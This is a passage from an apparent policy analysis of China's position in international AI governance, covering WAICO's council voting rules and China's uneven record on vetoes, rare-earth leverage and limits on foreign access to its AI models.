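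The Council tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 29 signatories ratified and only the minimum of 20 attended and voted, 14 votes would be enough, though Magliveras gives the figure as 13. China has no veto under this rule. However, the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and Magliveras worries that a tiny group could begin making decisions before most signatories had joined.

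A capability threshold would have made such an organisation almost impossible. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, and China is the only one with a developer on Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. If WAICO had required that much training compute for a vote, only China could have voted.

China may still have most of the influence in WAICO, even with equal votes. It hosts the headquarters, and Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years. SESEC, which follows Chinese standards policy for European standards bodies, considers it an open question whether WAICO will be pluralistic or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards in practice. China also gives up little for now by accepting equal votes, because WAICO mainly works on cooperation, training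 and policy alignment, and has no power to stop a member's training run.

Where China has had more to lose, it has been less consistent. It kept the veto over the AIIB's president, and it holds one of the five permanent vetoes over amendments to the NPT. It also mines around 70 per cent of some key rare earths, according to Energy Daily, and Reuters reports that it has used its hold on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war with the United States. In July 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China opposed technological blockades (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). A month later Reuters reported that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models.

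China rejects the charge that it holds others back. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that China "never pulls up the ladder from any country" and pointed to the infrastructure and affordable technology it provides (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*). China could also fairly say that limits on its models might have a security purpose. The United States gives the same kind of reason for its controls on chips.

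The offer of a seat on the two-member council in MIRI's draft would test China's position more than WAICO has. Accepting would protect China from American decisions in a way that no vote in WAICO can, but it would also make China part of an exclusive group of two.
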